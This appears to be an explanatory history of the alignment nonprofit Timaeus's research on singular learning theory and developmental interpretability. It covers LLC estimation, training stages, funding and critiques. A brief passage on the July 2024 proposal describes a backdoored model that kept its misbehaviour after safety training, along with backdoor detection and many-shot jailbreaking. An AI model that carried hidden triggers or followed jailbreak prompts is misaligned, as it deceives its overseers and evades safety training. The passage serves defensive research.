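# Timaeus's progress reports on developmental interpretability, 2023 to 2026

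## What the founders set out to test in 2023

Timaeus was a nonprofit research organisation that worked on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. It ran from October 2023 until 2026, when it merged into Resolution, another alignment nonprofit. Its researchers drew on singular learning theory (SLT), a mathematical theory of statistical learning that Sumio Watanabe founded. Their main programme, developmental interpretability, seeks to understand a trained neural network by studying how its internal structure forms during training.

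Timaeus announced its launch with a core team of three. Jesse Hoogland, the executive director, and Stan van Wingerden, who ran operations and finances, both had master's degrees in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who handled strategy and outreach, was a doctoral student at University College London with a background in mathematics. *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, a 2024 funding application from Timaeus, credits Daniel Murfet with originating the research agenda and describes Murfet as senior author on many of the team's papers. Murfet was a mathematician at the University of Melbourne who specialized in SLT and algebraic geometry. Murfet later gave up tenure to work on SLT for alignment and, as Hoogland wrote in 2026, served as Timaeus's head of research.

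### Singular models and the local learning coefficient

A neural network computes its output using a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error on data. The loss can be pictured as a landscape, with a height for every possible parameter setting, and training as a path that leads mostly downhill.

SLT studies the same landscape using Bayesian statistics, which starts with a prior probability φ(w) for each parameter setting w. After n data samples, the posterior probability of w is proportional to φ(w) exp(−nL(w)), where L(w) is the loss at w. As n grows, probability shifts toward settings with low loss.

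In classical statistics the posterior then narrows steadily around one best setting, a result that holds for regular models. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as regular if every parameter setting gives a different probability distribution and its Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. This matrix measures how strongly small parameter changes alter the model's predictions. Any other model is singular. Neural networks are singular because many changes to their parameters don't affect what they compute. For example, if a neuron never fires, the weights leading into it can vary, within limits, without changing the output.

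This freedom makes the parameter count a poor measure of a network's complexity. The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, replaces it. For a minimum of the loss and a small tolerance ε, V(ε) is the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. A low λ means that a relatively large volume of nearby settings performs almost as well as the minimum. Lau and colleagues also describe λ as roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the solution when an already small error is halved.

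Two loss functions, each with two parameters, show the difference. For L = w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. For L = w₁²w₂², the loss is zero wherever either parameter is zero, so the low-loss settings form a cross along the two axes. Within the square where both parameters lie between −1 and 1, the area of the cross shrinks like √ε times a logarithmic factor, so λ = 1/2. When ε = 0.0001, the disc covers about 0.008% of that square and the cross covers about 5.6%.

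A regular model with d parameters always has a coefficient λ of d/2, which gives 1 for the first function. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), λ is at most d/2 in a singular model and often less. Researchers usually cannot derive λ for real networks, so they estimate it by sampling parameters around the trained ones and measuring how much the loss rises.

### The free energy formula

The LLC matters for learning because it determines, together with the loss, where the posterior concentrates. Consider a region of parameter space around one solution. Its total posterior weight is, up to a common factor, the integral of φ(w) exp(−nL(w)) over the region. Most of the contribution comes from settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by no more than about 1/n, and the volume of those settings is roughly (1/n)^λ. The weight is therefore about exp(−nL) × n^(−λ). The negative logarithm of this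 weight is the free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

The logarithm is natural. Watanabe's full expansion also has a log log n term and a remainder that stays bounded in probability. The region with the lowest free energy holds most of the posterior. Since nL grows faster than λ log n, a region with lower complexity (λ) can have the lower free energy despite a higher loss (L) when data are scarce, but not once n is large enough.

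Suppose a network has two candidate solutions. Solution A has a loss of 0.110 and λ = 5. Solution B has a lower loss, 0.100, but is more complex, with λ = 20.

| Samples (n) | F of solution A | F of solution B | Lower free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 144.5 | 238.2 | A |
| 10,000 | 1,146.1 | 1,184.2 | A |
| 14,400 | 1,631.9 | 1,631.5 | about equal |
| 20,000 | 2,249.5 | 2,198.1 | B |

The two free energies are equal when 0.010n = 15 log n, which happens near n = 14,400. The switch is abrupt because posterior weight depends exponentially on free energy. The odds are about 150 to 1 in favour of A at 13,800 samples, and about 130 to 1 in favour of B at 14,900. This jump of the posterior from one kind of solution to another is a phase transition in SLT's sense.

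Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, found such a jump in a real but very small network. Their model compresses six input features into two dimensions, so its weights form six arrows in a plane. Many of its solutions are regular polygons. The pentagon, which represents five features and drops the sixth, has a loss of 0.06874 and λ = 7. The hexagon represents all six and has a loss of 0.04819 and λ = 8.5. Its λ is 1.5 higher because it fixes three parameters that the pentagon leaves free, and each adds one half.

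The formula predicts a switch from pentagon to hexagon at 601 samples when it includes a constant term for the influence of the prior. Chen and colleagues drew samples from the actual posterior, using ten datasets at each sample size, and saw the switch between 600 and 700. Without the constant term, the formula predicts a switch near 445. This shorter version is a rough guide at these sample sizes and is most reliable when n is large.

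### The agenda of July 2023

The founders based their programme on this picture. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and van Wingerden) presented it on 12 July 2023, after a summit on SLT and alignment. The paper proposed following a network through training and explaining one phase transition at a time, much as a developmental biologist explains an animal by the steps that lead to it from the embryo. It compared this approach with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network into features and circuits, usually after training has finished.

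Olsson and colleagues had already found that language models acquire induction heads, components that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, in a fairly sudden change early in training. Elhage and colleagues had seen sudden drops in the loss of the toy model that Chen and colleagues later analysed. Hoogland and colleagues' working hypothesis was that "enough emerges this way to make phase transitions a valid organizing principle", though they did not think that networks learn everything this way. They called testing the hypothesis an immediate priority.

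Hoogland and colleagues also conjectured that most of what deep learning researchers call phase transitions during training are genuine phase transitions in the sense of SLT. SLT describes a probability distribution that changes as samples accumulate, whereas ordinary training uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves a single parameter setting step by step. They conceded that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition for a single particle, which is what one training run resembles, but reasoned that both kinds of transition have a common cause in the geometry of the loss landscape.

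A common cause makes a connection likely but doesn't show what the connection is. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, reviewed the post by Hoogland and colleagues and thought the agenda was among the most interesting in the field, but saw two gaps in SLT. The first was this unexplained connection. Exact Bayesian inference is computationally intractable, so SLT needs to be extended to cover SGD or some other tractable procedure. The second was that SLT didn't explain how neural network architectures differ from singular models in general. Kosoy also doubted that phase transitions should be central to the agenda. SLT might explain how networks generalise from their training data whether or not they learn in jumps, and explaining generalisation could matter more for alignment.

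The founders at first hoped for modest benefits. If researchers could detect when a network's structure changed and in which weights, they would know when and where to apply other interpretability tools. Ideally, developers could prevent dangerous capabilities or misaligned values from forming, or abort training when they saw the transition begin. The founders hoped eventually to read the "program" of a trained network largely from the record of its transitions.

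Hoogland and colleagues also set out how the agenda could fail, under the heading "Axes of Failure":

- **Too infrequent.** Only a small fraction of the important structures form in phase transitions, and networks acquire almost everything else gradually.
- **Too frequent.** Transitions happen almost constantly in some part of the weights, with no good way to sort the important ones from the rest.
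- **Too large.** Many transitions involve most of the model and do not break down further, so researchers have to reinterpret the whole network each time.
- **Too isolated.** Important structures do form in transitions, but nobody can combine them into a quantitative understanding of the final model.

They offered evidence only against "too large". They cited work showing that networks can learn well when training is confined to a very small subspace of the parameters, and that pruning, which removes many of a network's weights, often does little harm. In October Timaeus described a doubt close to "too infrequent" as the strongest critique it knew. It said that transitions certainly occur, but that nobody had shown how common they are or whether they make a good target for alignment.

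### A six-month test

The plan had two phases. In Phase 1, six months of "sanity checks", the team would assemble a library of transitions and analyse each with existing tools. The founders expected that they would then have a clear idea of whether the approach "has legs". In Phase 2, the team would build new theoretical and experimental measures that gave finer information about the structure forming in each transition.

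They raised the money for Phase 1 through Manifund, a platform where donors fund charitable projects. The grant came to $144,650, which later posts gave as $142,000 and $145,000. The main funders included Evan Hubinger, who had supervised Hoogland in a training programme for alignment researchers and who also advised Timaeus. For this the team undertook to:

- complete the analysis of the toy model of superposition;
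- carry out a similar analysis for induction heads;
- take a range of models already known to contain circuits, look for transitions during their training, classify the weights involved, and compare the results with the circuits found at the end;
- conduct a confidential assessment of the risk that the work would speed up AI capabilities.

The first two items were narrow enough for an outsider to check. The third was the real test of the working hypothesis, but a good result on known circuits would be weaker evidence about the rest of a network. The circuits researchers have already found are likely to be the large and distinct ones, which may also be the most likely to form abruptly. The founders also set no threshold for how much structure would count as "enough", and they told donors they expected to gather enough evidence "to confirm" that the programme was viable.

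The fourth item was by its nature closed to outside inspection. The founders declined to describe how their work might accelerate capabilities. They thought the risk quite low for the next year but were less confident about the longer term, so they budgeted for a fellowship to study the risk. When a reader of the October announcement asked about publication policy, Timaeus replied that it did not publish by default and decided project by project.

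In the Manifund proposal, the founders also expected concrete new techniques for AI alignment within two years, or by about mid-2025. They thought that, if the project succeeded, their approach would be one of the main lines of technical alignment work within a few years. In October, Timaeus said in the Effective Altruism Forum version of its announcement that it could use another $500,000 and that, if the research went as expected, it would try to raise between $1 million and $5 million in the second quarter of 2024.

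### What counts as a phase transition

A commenter on the October announcement objected to the term "phase transition", on which the whole agenda rested, and asked whether anyone had established that such transitions occur in the training of networks larger than toy models. In physics, a phase transition involves a change in the minima of some energy. Many loss curves are S-shaped, staying flat, dropping quickly and flattening again, but that shape does not show that such a change took place.

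The commenter had another explanation for induction heads, from a post called "Multi-Component Learning and S-Curves". When a capability depends on several components, improving one of them helps little until the others work too. Progress under ordinary gradient descent therefore follows an S-curve, starting slowly and speeding up as the components begin to reinforce one another. This explanation does not involve a Bayesian posterior.

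Murfet answered by separating two meanings. A Bayesian phase transition is the jump worked through above, in which the posterior moves from one region to another at some critical number of samples. Murfet classed it as a first-order phase transition in the sense of statistical physics, once one treats the posterior as a Boltzmann distribution, the physicist's rule for how likely a system is to be in a state of given energy. A dynamical transition happens in a training run. For a time the run stays under the influence of one critical point of the loss, a place where the landscape is level, and afterwards under the influence of another. The clearest sign is a pair of plateaus in the loss, though larger systems may not show them. (In its report of February 2024 Timaeus wrote of "developmental stages" in a small language model.)

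Murfet agreed that the link between the two kinds of transition was not obvious, and pointed to Chen and colleagues' hypothesis that each dynamical transition has an underlying Bayesian transition between the same two phases. The free energy formula makes this partly testable. A dynamical transition lowers the loss. If λ rises at the same time, then for large n the free energies of the two phases must cross at some sample size, as they do for solutions A and B. Researchers can therefore estimate λ before and after a transition to see whether it rose.

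In the toy model, Chen and colleagues generally saw "opposing staircases", in which each drop in the loss came with a jump in estimated λ. Their analysis pointed to a Bayesian counterpart for all but two of the dynamical transitions they observed, and was inconclusive for those two. But their best-confirmed Bayesian transition, the switch from pentagon to hexagon, never appeared in their training runs, and they stated that there is no necessary relation between the two kinds of transition. Looking for a rise in λ is also a fairly weak test. A rise shows that a Bayesian transition could exist, but leaves open whether it has anything to do with why the training run moved when it did. An S-curve from several interacting components might also pass the test.

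Murfet answered the commenter's original question by conceding that the existence of Bayesian phase transitions in networks beyond toy size was "not established yet", but thought one could be reasonably confident that they exist. Work on induction heads was under way but not ready to share. The commenter accepted the distinction and asked people who write "phase transition" to make clear whether they mean an S-shaped curve or something more precise.

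The exchange also exposed a loose analogy in the July agenda. Hoogland and colleagues had argued, by analogy with second-order phase transitions, that transitions would be easy to find and might take the same form in different networks. In second-order transitions, measurable quantities diverge and very different materials behave alike near the critical point. First-order transitions, such as the boiling of water, generally lack these properties. If the Bayesian transitions are first-order, as Murfet wrote, both claims need some other support.

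When asked whether there might be too many transitions for them to be useful, Murfet guessed that they come in a range of sizes, and that researchers would find the large ones first and then smaller ones as their tools improved. The agenda could also fail, then, if there were a few large, obvious transitions, a wide gap in size, and then everything that matters for alignment among transitions so small that studying them takes a great deal of computation or much more sophisticated ideas.

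John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought the founders had undersold their case. In a comment on the post by Hoogland and colleagues, Wentworth argued that observers have plenty of warning and can extrapolate a network's behaviour as long as it changes slowly, but that extrapolation fails at phase transitions, which makes them the most important points to detect for safety. This answers the objection that phase transitions are "too infrequent" better than anything in the July post, because even a few sudden changes would be worth detecting if they were the ones that took observers by surprise.

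The approach depends on finding transitions in time, and the loss may not reveal them. Murfet noted that the loss averages over many thousands of subtasks, so a new circuit that serves one of them may barely change it. Another commenter, Mikhail Samin, asked whether researchers could see the conditions for a transition before it happened. Murfet replied that training and test performance lag behind the underlying change, and that in the team's limited experience, for instance with the toy model, the learning coefficient showed a transition under way earlier than they did. Murfet did not know whether that was early enough to catch a structure as it begins to form.

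## The first report and the 2024 search for funding

Timaeus published its first progress report, *Timaeus's First Four Months*, on 28 February 2024. It organised the report around two questions. The first was whether SLT is useful in deep learning, which depended on whether researchers could estimate its central quantities for large networks and whether its predictions held for realistic models. The second was whether structure in neural networks forms in phase transitions, which was the founding hypothesis. Timaeus wrote that its research had "significantly reduced these uncertainties" and that it was substantially more confident in the agenda.

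The evidence came from four papers. Timaeus noted that two of them, Lau and colleagues' paper on the LLC and Chen and colleagues' study of the toy model, were mostly or entirely complete before it launched in October. The two newer papers were a test of the LLC estimator and a study of two small transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

### How researchers estimate the LLC

Nobody can directly measure the volume that defines the LLC in a space with millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues sample nearby parameter settings instead:

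1. Start at the trained parameters, w*.
2. Move the parameters slightly. Each move combines a step downhill on the loss for a small batch of data, a pull back towards w*, and random noise.
3. Repeat this many times, discard the early moves, and average the loss over the rest.
4. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply the difference by n/log n, where n is the number of data samples.

The estimate is therefore:

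λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average sampled loss − loss at w*)

The moves follow a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. With step size η and pull strength γ, each move changes w by

(η/2) × [−(n / log n) ∇L(w) + γ(w* − w)] + Gaussian noise of variance η

where ∇L(w) is the gradient of the loss on the batch. Over many moves, the parameters visit each setting with a probability roughly proportional to exp(−nL(w)/log n), apart from the effect of the pull. This is a flattened version of the Bayesian posterior.

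The rescaling in step 4 follows from the definition of the LLC. If the volume of settings with excess loss below t grows as t^λ, then settings with excess loss near t have total weight proportional to t^(λ−1) exp(−nt/log n). The average of t under this weighting is λ log n / n, so multiplying by n/log n recovers λ. With a million samples, n/log n is about 72,400, so an average excess loss of 0.001 gives an LLC of about 72.

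Small batches make the method practical on large datasets, but they remove the mathematical guarantee that the samples come from the right distribution. In 2023, Lau and colleagues recovered known values of the learning coefficient only in two-dimensional toy models. For networks of about 2 million parameters, they showed only that repeated runs produced similar estimates. In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) checked whether the estimator measured the learning coefficient.

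Furman and Lau's main test used deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply their input by matrices. Such a network computes a single linear map, but many combinations of matrices give the same map, so the model is singular. Miki Aoyagi had recently derived exact learning coefficients for these networks. Furman and Lau generated random networks of many sizes, and their estimates closely matched Aoyagi's values up to 100 million parameters. The estimates still matched when they first had to find a minimum by ordinary training.

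They also ran two tests on small nonlinear networks. In a network with two hidden layers of twenty neurons each, the estimator gave nearly the same results as a slower method that uses the whole dataset for every step. In the other test, they shrank the weights of one layer and enlarged those of the next by the same factor, which leaves the network's output unchanged. The estimate stayed the same as this factor varied over eight orders of magnitude, though Furman and Lau had to use the known factor to adjust the sampler by hand.

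These results support Timaeus's claim about deep linear networks, although they compare two different quantities. Aoyagi's formula gives the global learning coefficient, the smallest LLC among the best solutions, while Furman and Lau measured the LLC at one randomly chosen solution. They expected the two to be close but were not certain. For large nonlinear networks, there are no exact values to compare with, and Furman and Lau wrote that checking accuracy there would need substantial new mathematics.

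Researchers therefore mostly compare estimates with each other, for instance between checkpoints of one training run, so the ordering matters more than the absolute values. Chen and colleagues found that their estimator gave impossible negative values at some highly singular points of the toy model but still ranked the points correctly. *From Global to Local* (2025) later compared sampling methods on deep linear networks, partly by how well they preserved this ordering, and reported signs that the best method may depend on network size.

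### From transitions to stages

Timaeus reported that structure forms in phase transitions in the toy model. Chen and colleagues had chosen conditions that made such transitions easy to see. They started one set of training runs near a four-sided arrangement with high loss, so that the runs would pass through several other arrangements as the loss fell. But they also started 400 runs from random samples of the posterior, and these too paused at loss values matching the known solutions.

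Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) provided evidence from larger models in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*. They studied in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier parts of its input to predict later parts, in two transformers. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and solved regression problems. Each input contained example pairs generated by a hidden linear rule, and the model had to apply the rule to a new case.

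The researchers estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, lightly smoothed the resulting curve, and marked a boundary wherever it went flat. Only then did they look for changes in the model's structure and behaviour between the boundaries. In a later version of the paper, retitled *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, they reported these stages:

| Model | Training steps | Main changes |
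|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Learns which token (word or word fragment) tends to follow which |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Learns common three- and four-token sequences and begins to use position |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Forms heads that attend to the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads and acquires in-context learning |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns the best guess that ignores the examples |
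| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Acquires in-context learning |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs as many weights in its final normalisation layer go to zero |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | Continues this change, which spreads to earlier layers |

Each model also had a fifth stage in which the researchers found no significant change. Training runs with other random seeds divided into similar stages.

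Timaeus wrote that changes in the LLC "predict" phase transitions, but the papers support a weaker claim. Hoogland and colleagues found that changes in the LLC roughly coincide with changes in the model, and left establishing a causal connection to future work. Furman and Lau noted that in deep linear networks the loss already reveals the same changes. The final version of the transformer paper, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2025), was also more cautious than earlier versions, dropping "Drives" from the title and describing the findings as "suggestive evidence" of a link.

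The stages were often slow. The regression model took 39,000 steps to acquire in-context learning. Timaeus explained that the transitions were consistent with Bayesian phase transitions but not necessarily fast in training steps, so it had begun to call them "developmental stages", a term from developmental biology.

Even the claim of consistency is doubtful for some stages. In the usual Bayesian transition, the loss falls and the LLC rises, but the estimated LLC fell during the language model's third stage and the regression model's third and fourth. If the loss also falls or stays level, the later solution has the lower free energy at every large sample size, so the formula predicts no switch to it as the amount of data grows. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged that a full theoretical account of these stages was an open problem.

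The new term also changed the meaning of two of the founders' failure conditions. "Too infrequent" had covered networks that learn almost everything gradually. Since a stage can be gradual, slow learning no longer counts against the programme, which makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Researchers can still ask how much important structure is visible in the LLC curve. Hoogland and colleagues expected only large-scale changes, such as the start of in-context learning, to be visible there.

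The concern that stages might be "too frequent" seemed less serious, because five are few enough to study one by one. But the number is small partly because the method does not count pauses too slight to flatten the smoothed curve. The language model's second stage included several developments, among them the first signs that the heads that later formed the induction circuit were working together. Separating these changes requires a finer measure than the LLC of the whole model. Timaeus concluded that "enough important structure" forms in discrete stages for the approach to be viable but, as in 2023, did not define "enough".

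Gradual stages also weaken Wentworth's case for the programme, which relied on sudden changes that could not be predicted by extrapolation. Timaeus could still argue for the programme on different grounds, because some stages were "hidden". The loss changed little during them, so someone watching only the loss could miss even a long stage.

### Staff, money and deadlines

By February 2024 Timaeus had six people: the three core team members, two research assistants and a research lead. It paid well below standard rates in AI safety research and warned that it would eventually lose excellent researchers as a result. It had enough money to last until October. In the report, Timaeus said its main bottleneck was a shortage of senior researchers who could set directions and lead projects. It also asked for more computing power.

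Timaeus made several promises with dates:

- It aimed to analyse GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, by the end of 2024. The smallest version has about 124 million parameters, roughly forty times as many as the language model in the transformer study.
- By mid-year, it expected to have some idea of whether automated circuit discovery was feasible. This would mean tools that find where circuits form, what they do and how they connect.
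- It would publish an outline of a wider research agenda in the coming months. One new direction, structural generalisation, would study how a model's internal structures shape its predictions when the inputs change. Another, the geometry of program synthesis, would study which solutions learning favours, with the aim of understanding goal-directedness and power-seeking.
- It would report further results in late May.

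The May update does not appear in the list of Hoogland's posts on LessWrong, the forum where Timaeus published its reports. The next posts listed are *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, a companion to the transformer paper, on 20 March and a hiring notice on 12 July. The next general report came on 20 February 2025. Murfet did discuss the programme at length on 7 May in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024).

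### Skalse's criticism

In the February report, Timaeus also pointed readers to a critic of SLT, Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher who had worked on generalisation in neural networks. On 19 November 2023, in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse (2023) had argued that SLT does not explain this generalisation. Skalse started from a familiar puzzle. A network with 500,000 parameters, trained on 50,000 images of handwritten digits, usually does well on new images, but a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points would probably do badly on new points. Redundant parameters cannot fully explain the difference, because the same network can often fit randomly assigned labels too, which means it can represent many functions that generalise badly.

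SLT suggests that learning favours regions with low λ, that these regions contain simple functions, and that simple functions generalise well. Skalse rejected the second claim. Whether a low λ goes with a simple function depends on how the model maps parameters to functions, and SLT's general theorems assume nothing about that mapping. Skalse gave the example of a 15-parameter model that represents polynomials of degree four. According to Skalse, x⁴ has a lower λ in this model than simpler functions that fit the same data point. Such a model satisfies the assumptions of SLT but should generalise badly from little data. It would generalise well with unlimited data, but classical theory already explains that.

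Murfet was not sure that λ behaved this way in Skalse's example, but agreed that one could build a model in which it did. Murfet replied that λ measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct solution within a particular model, which differs from the simplicity of the function itself. Murfet added that SLT came close to explaining how models with too many parameters can generalise at all, but was far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Skalse replied that this was "basically exactly" the criticism.

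They still disagreed about how much SLT contributes to the second question. Murfet cited a formula of Watanabe's for the expected error on new data:

G(n) = L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

Here L₀ is roughly the lowest achievable loss and ν is another quantity from SLT, the singular fluctuation. With this formula, the question becomes why L₀, λ and ν are low for neural networks on natural data. Skalse accepted that this was progress but preferred to study the map from parameters to functions directly. In Skalse's view, simple functions take up exponentially more of a neural network's parameter space than complex ones, and training resembles random sampling from the parameters that fit the data. If that is right, it explains generalisation without SLT. Another commenter thought this explanation was very close to the definition of λ.

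Murfet also called Skalse's criticism of the messaging about SLT fair. Some people had come away from introductory posts, including one by Hoogland titled "Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick", believing that SLT had solved the second question. Murfet said that, for the moment, SLT's value lay in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure, and Skalse agreed that it could probably help there. The criticism therefore doesn't undermine the main findings of the February report, which concern measurement and stages of training. It applies more directly to what Timaeus proposed next.

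### The July 2024 proposal

In July 2024 Timaeus asked for $670,000 on Manifund to apply its methods to immediate safety problems over eight months. It had raised $800,000 since October 2023 from Manifund and three other funders, enough to last until 1 January 2025. The request included $355,000 for researchers' pay, $145,000 for the core team and support staff, and $55,000 for computing. It was less than the $1 million to $5 million Timaeus had hoped to raise in the second quarter, but Timaeus was also applying to other funders.

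Timaeus proposed four new projects, several of which relied on refined (then called "restricted") LLCs. To compute one, researchers vary only some of the weights, such as those of a single attention head, or measure the loss on only one kind of data, such as code.

- **Simplicity biases and deceptive alignment.** Hubinger and colleagues had trained a language model to misbehave when it saw a particular trigger. Further training against the behaviour failed to remove it and instead taught the model to respond to a more specific trigger. They suspected that training prefers simple modifications, and Timaeus planned to study this using the free energy formula and refined LLCs.
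- **Backdoor detection.** A model with a hidden trigger may process slightly different kinds of input in unexpectedly different ways. Timaeus expected LLCs restricted to particular data to reveal this.
- **Many-shot jailbreaking.** A long prompt full of examples can lead a model to ignore its safety training. Timaeus wanted to study how the model's method of computation changes over the course of such a prompt.
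- **An understanding-based evaluation.** This would combine the other work into a test that examines a model's internal computation as well as its behaviour, and demonstrate it on simple engineered cases of deception and backdoors.

Timaeus described the LLC as "now ready to be applied to models with billions of parameters". This claim went well beyond the published checks, which stopped at 100 million parameters and used linear networks at that size. Timaeus reported only limited experience with the smallest GPT-2 but saw no fundamental obstacle to going further. By February 2025, it reported having scaled estimation to billions of parameters. The proposal contained no verdict on automated circuit discovery, though one had been due by mid-year.

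The scientific case also relied on SLT as "a theory of generalization". The central question was whether safety training carries over to situations it did not cover, and SLT had few results on this. In early 2025 Hoogland discussed the problem with a commenter who compared SLT with VC theory, a classical approach that bounds the worst-case error across everything a model can represent. Hoogland argued that such bounds are useless for networks flexible enough to fit random labels. Asked for theorems about data unlike the training data, Hoogland granted that "existing work is about in-distribution generalization", meaning new data from the same source as the training data. Timaeus was working on the harder case but had published nothing on it. Another commenter pointed to two older papers by Watanabe, one of which gives an upper bound on Bayesian error when the test data come from a different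 distribution, though such a bound is still far from a prediction of how a language model will behave after safety training.

Adam Gleave, who led the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, endorsed Timaeus on the proposal's page. Gleave was impressed by how quickly Timaeus had assembled a strong team and produced research, and gave it some credit for making the study of networks throughout training more popular. But Gleave had not evaluated the research in depth and did not know SLT well enough to judge whether the approach was tractable. Earlier theories had made Gleave sceptical of this type of work. The neural tangent kernel, for example, is an elegant approximation of how networks train, but it turned out not to explain very much. If SLT was a dead end, Gleave expected Timaeus to notice and move on.

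Gleave also declared two conflicts of interest. He advised Timaeus informally, meeting with them about once a month but holding no formal authority. Hoogland also worked from FAR.AI's shared office, so FAR.AI might earn a little more if Timaeus grew. Austin Chen approved the grant for Manifund, which accepts such conflicts when donors disclose them. Timaeus eventually received $80,680 of the $670,000 and did not attempt all four projects.

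## "Timaeus in 2024": results, scale and promises

Timaeus published its next general report, *Timaeus in 2024*, on 20 February 2025. The report claimed that a series of papers had verified basic predictions of SLT, that Timaeus's methods now worked on models with billions of parameters, and that Timaeus had a clearer plan for making those methods useful to AI safety. The evidence for the first claim included the earlier work on LLC estimation and developmental stages. The main additions were one study of individual attention heads and another of how a network moves from one solution to another.

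### How attention heads specialise

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) followed all sixteen heads of a small two-layer language model through training. The team had earlier found five stages in the same model's training.

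They used the refined LLC, measuring it for one attention head at a time with all other weights fixed. In some measurements, they also changed the data.

Wang and colleagues first sorted the heads into types by behaviour. Two attended to the previous token, one to the current token, and two were induction heads. The researchers called the other eleven "multigram heads", because these mostly help to predict common sequences of three or four tokens, which need not be adjacent. The refined LLCs of the heads followed similar curves early in training and then diverged. Standard clustering algorithms sorted the curves into groups that largely matched these types. In the second layer, all the algorithms separated the induction heads from the rest. The match was looser in the first layer, where a division into two groups put one multigram head with the previous-token and current-token heads.

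Changing the data revealed finer differences between heads. The two induction heads had almost equal refined LLCs on general text, but one had a much higher value on computer code. Wang and colleagues predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code. They disabled each head in turn and looked at which of the model's predictions worsened most. For the head with the higher value on code, these more often involved punctuation and special characters.

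They also found a new circuit with the same method. They used a one-layer transformer as a reference, since it can predict simple multigrams but cannot combine heads from different layers. From the third stage of training, the multigram heads in the first layer held less and less information about the reference model's predictions, while those in the second layer still gained some. The researchers suspected that the first-layer heads were shifting from predicting simple multigrams to supporting the second layer in harder tasks, such as closing nested brackets in the right order. To test this, they removed only the first-layer multigram heads' contribution to one bracket-matching head in the second layer. The loss on nested brackets rose, and the effect appeared at the point in training when they expected the heads' role to change.

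In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, an interview with Filan, Hoogland said this circuit seemed "every bit as fundamental as the induction circuit", but acknowledged that the team did not yet fully understand the model. The comparison was premature, because Wang and colleagues had found the circuit only in a two-layer model without the MLP layers of an ordinary transformer.

These results are evidence against the founders' fear that transitions would be "too large" to break down. The third and fourth stages involved many heads, but the heads changed at different times and in different directions, and the researchers could follow each one. The evidence is limited to a model with sixteen heads, where the architecture defines which weights belong to each head. In a large network, an important structure might be spread over parts of many heads, and the refined LLC does not identify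 which weights to measure. It also holds the other heads fixed while measuring one, so Wang and colleagues needed other tools to show that heads were working together.

Some of those tools could provide much of the same information. Resampling ablation, a standard method that replaces a head's output with its output on a different input, ranked the heads at the end of training in nearly the same order as the refined LLC. It also generally takes less compute. The refined LLC has a firmer theoretical basis and distinguished some heads more clearly, including the induction head that specialised in code, but ablation was better at picking out one unusual head in the first layer. The theory behind the refined LLC assumes the network is at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely midway through training. Wang and colleagues therefore did not vouch for the absolute values, though they had reason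 to think the ordering was correct.

### From a general solution to a memorised one

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) tested the free energy formula more directly in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of sixteen pairs (x, y). Each x was a list of eight numbers, and y was t·x plus noise of variance σ² = 0.125. The hidden vector t, called the task, came from a fixed set of M tasks. The model had to predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs.

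There are two good ways to do this. A model can memorise the M tasks and average them, giving most weight to those that fit the examples so far:

t̂ = Σ wₘtₘ / Σ wₘ, where wₘ = exp(−Σ (y − tₘ·x)² / 2σ²)

Or it can use ridge regression, a general method that needs no list of tasks:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY

The matrix X holds the earlier inputs, and Y holds the earlier outputs. Memorising gives the lowest possible loss on the training tasks, but ridge regression also works on new ones. Raventós and colleagues had already shown that the number of tasks affects which method a transformer ends up with, and Panwar and colleagues had noticed that some models approach ridge regression and later abandon it. To explain why, Carroll and colleagues reasoned that a longer list of tasks makes memorising more complex, and that it also reduces memorising's advantage in loss, because many random tasks together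 resemble the general case.

| Number of tasks | Expected loss and LLC of memorising, compared with ridge | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 6 | Much lower loss, lower LLC | Went straight to memorising |
| 16 to 128 | Lower loss, higher LLC | Approached ridge, then turned to memorising |
| 362 or more | Slightly lower loss, much higher LLC | Went to ridge and stayed there |

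Models with 6 or 8 tasks turned partly towards ridge on the way, and those with 182 or 256 ended between the two solutions.

The middle row involves the same tradeoff as solutions A and B in the explanation of the free energy formula, where the switch came at about 14,400 samples. If more tasks doubled the difference in LLC and halved the difference in loss, the switch would come at about 67,000 samples. By analogy, training should stay near ridge for longer as M grows.

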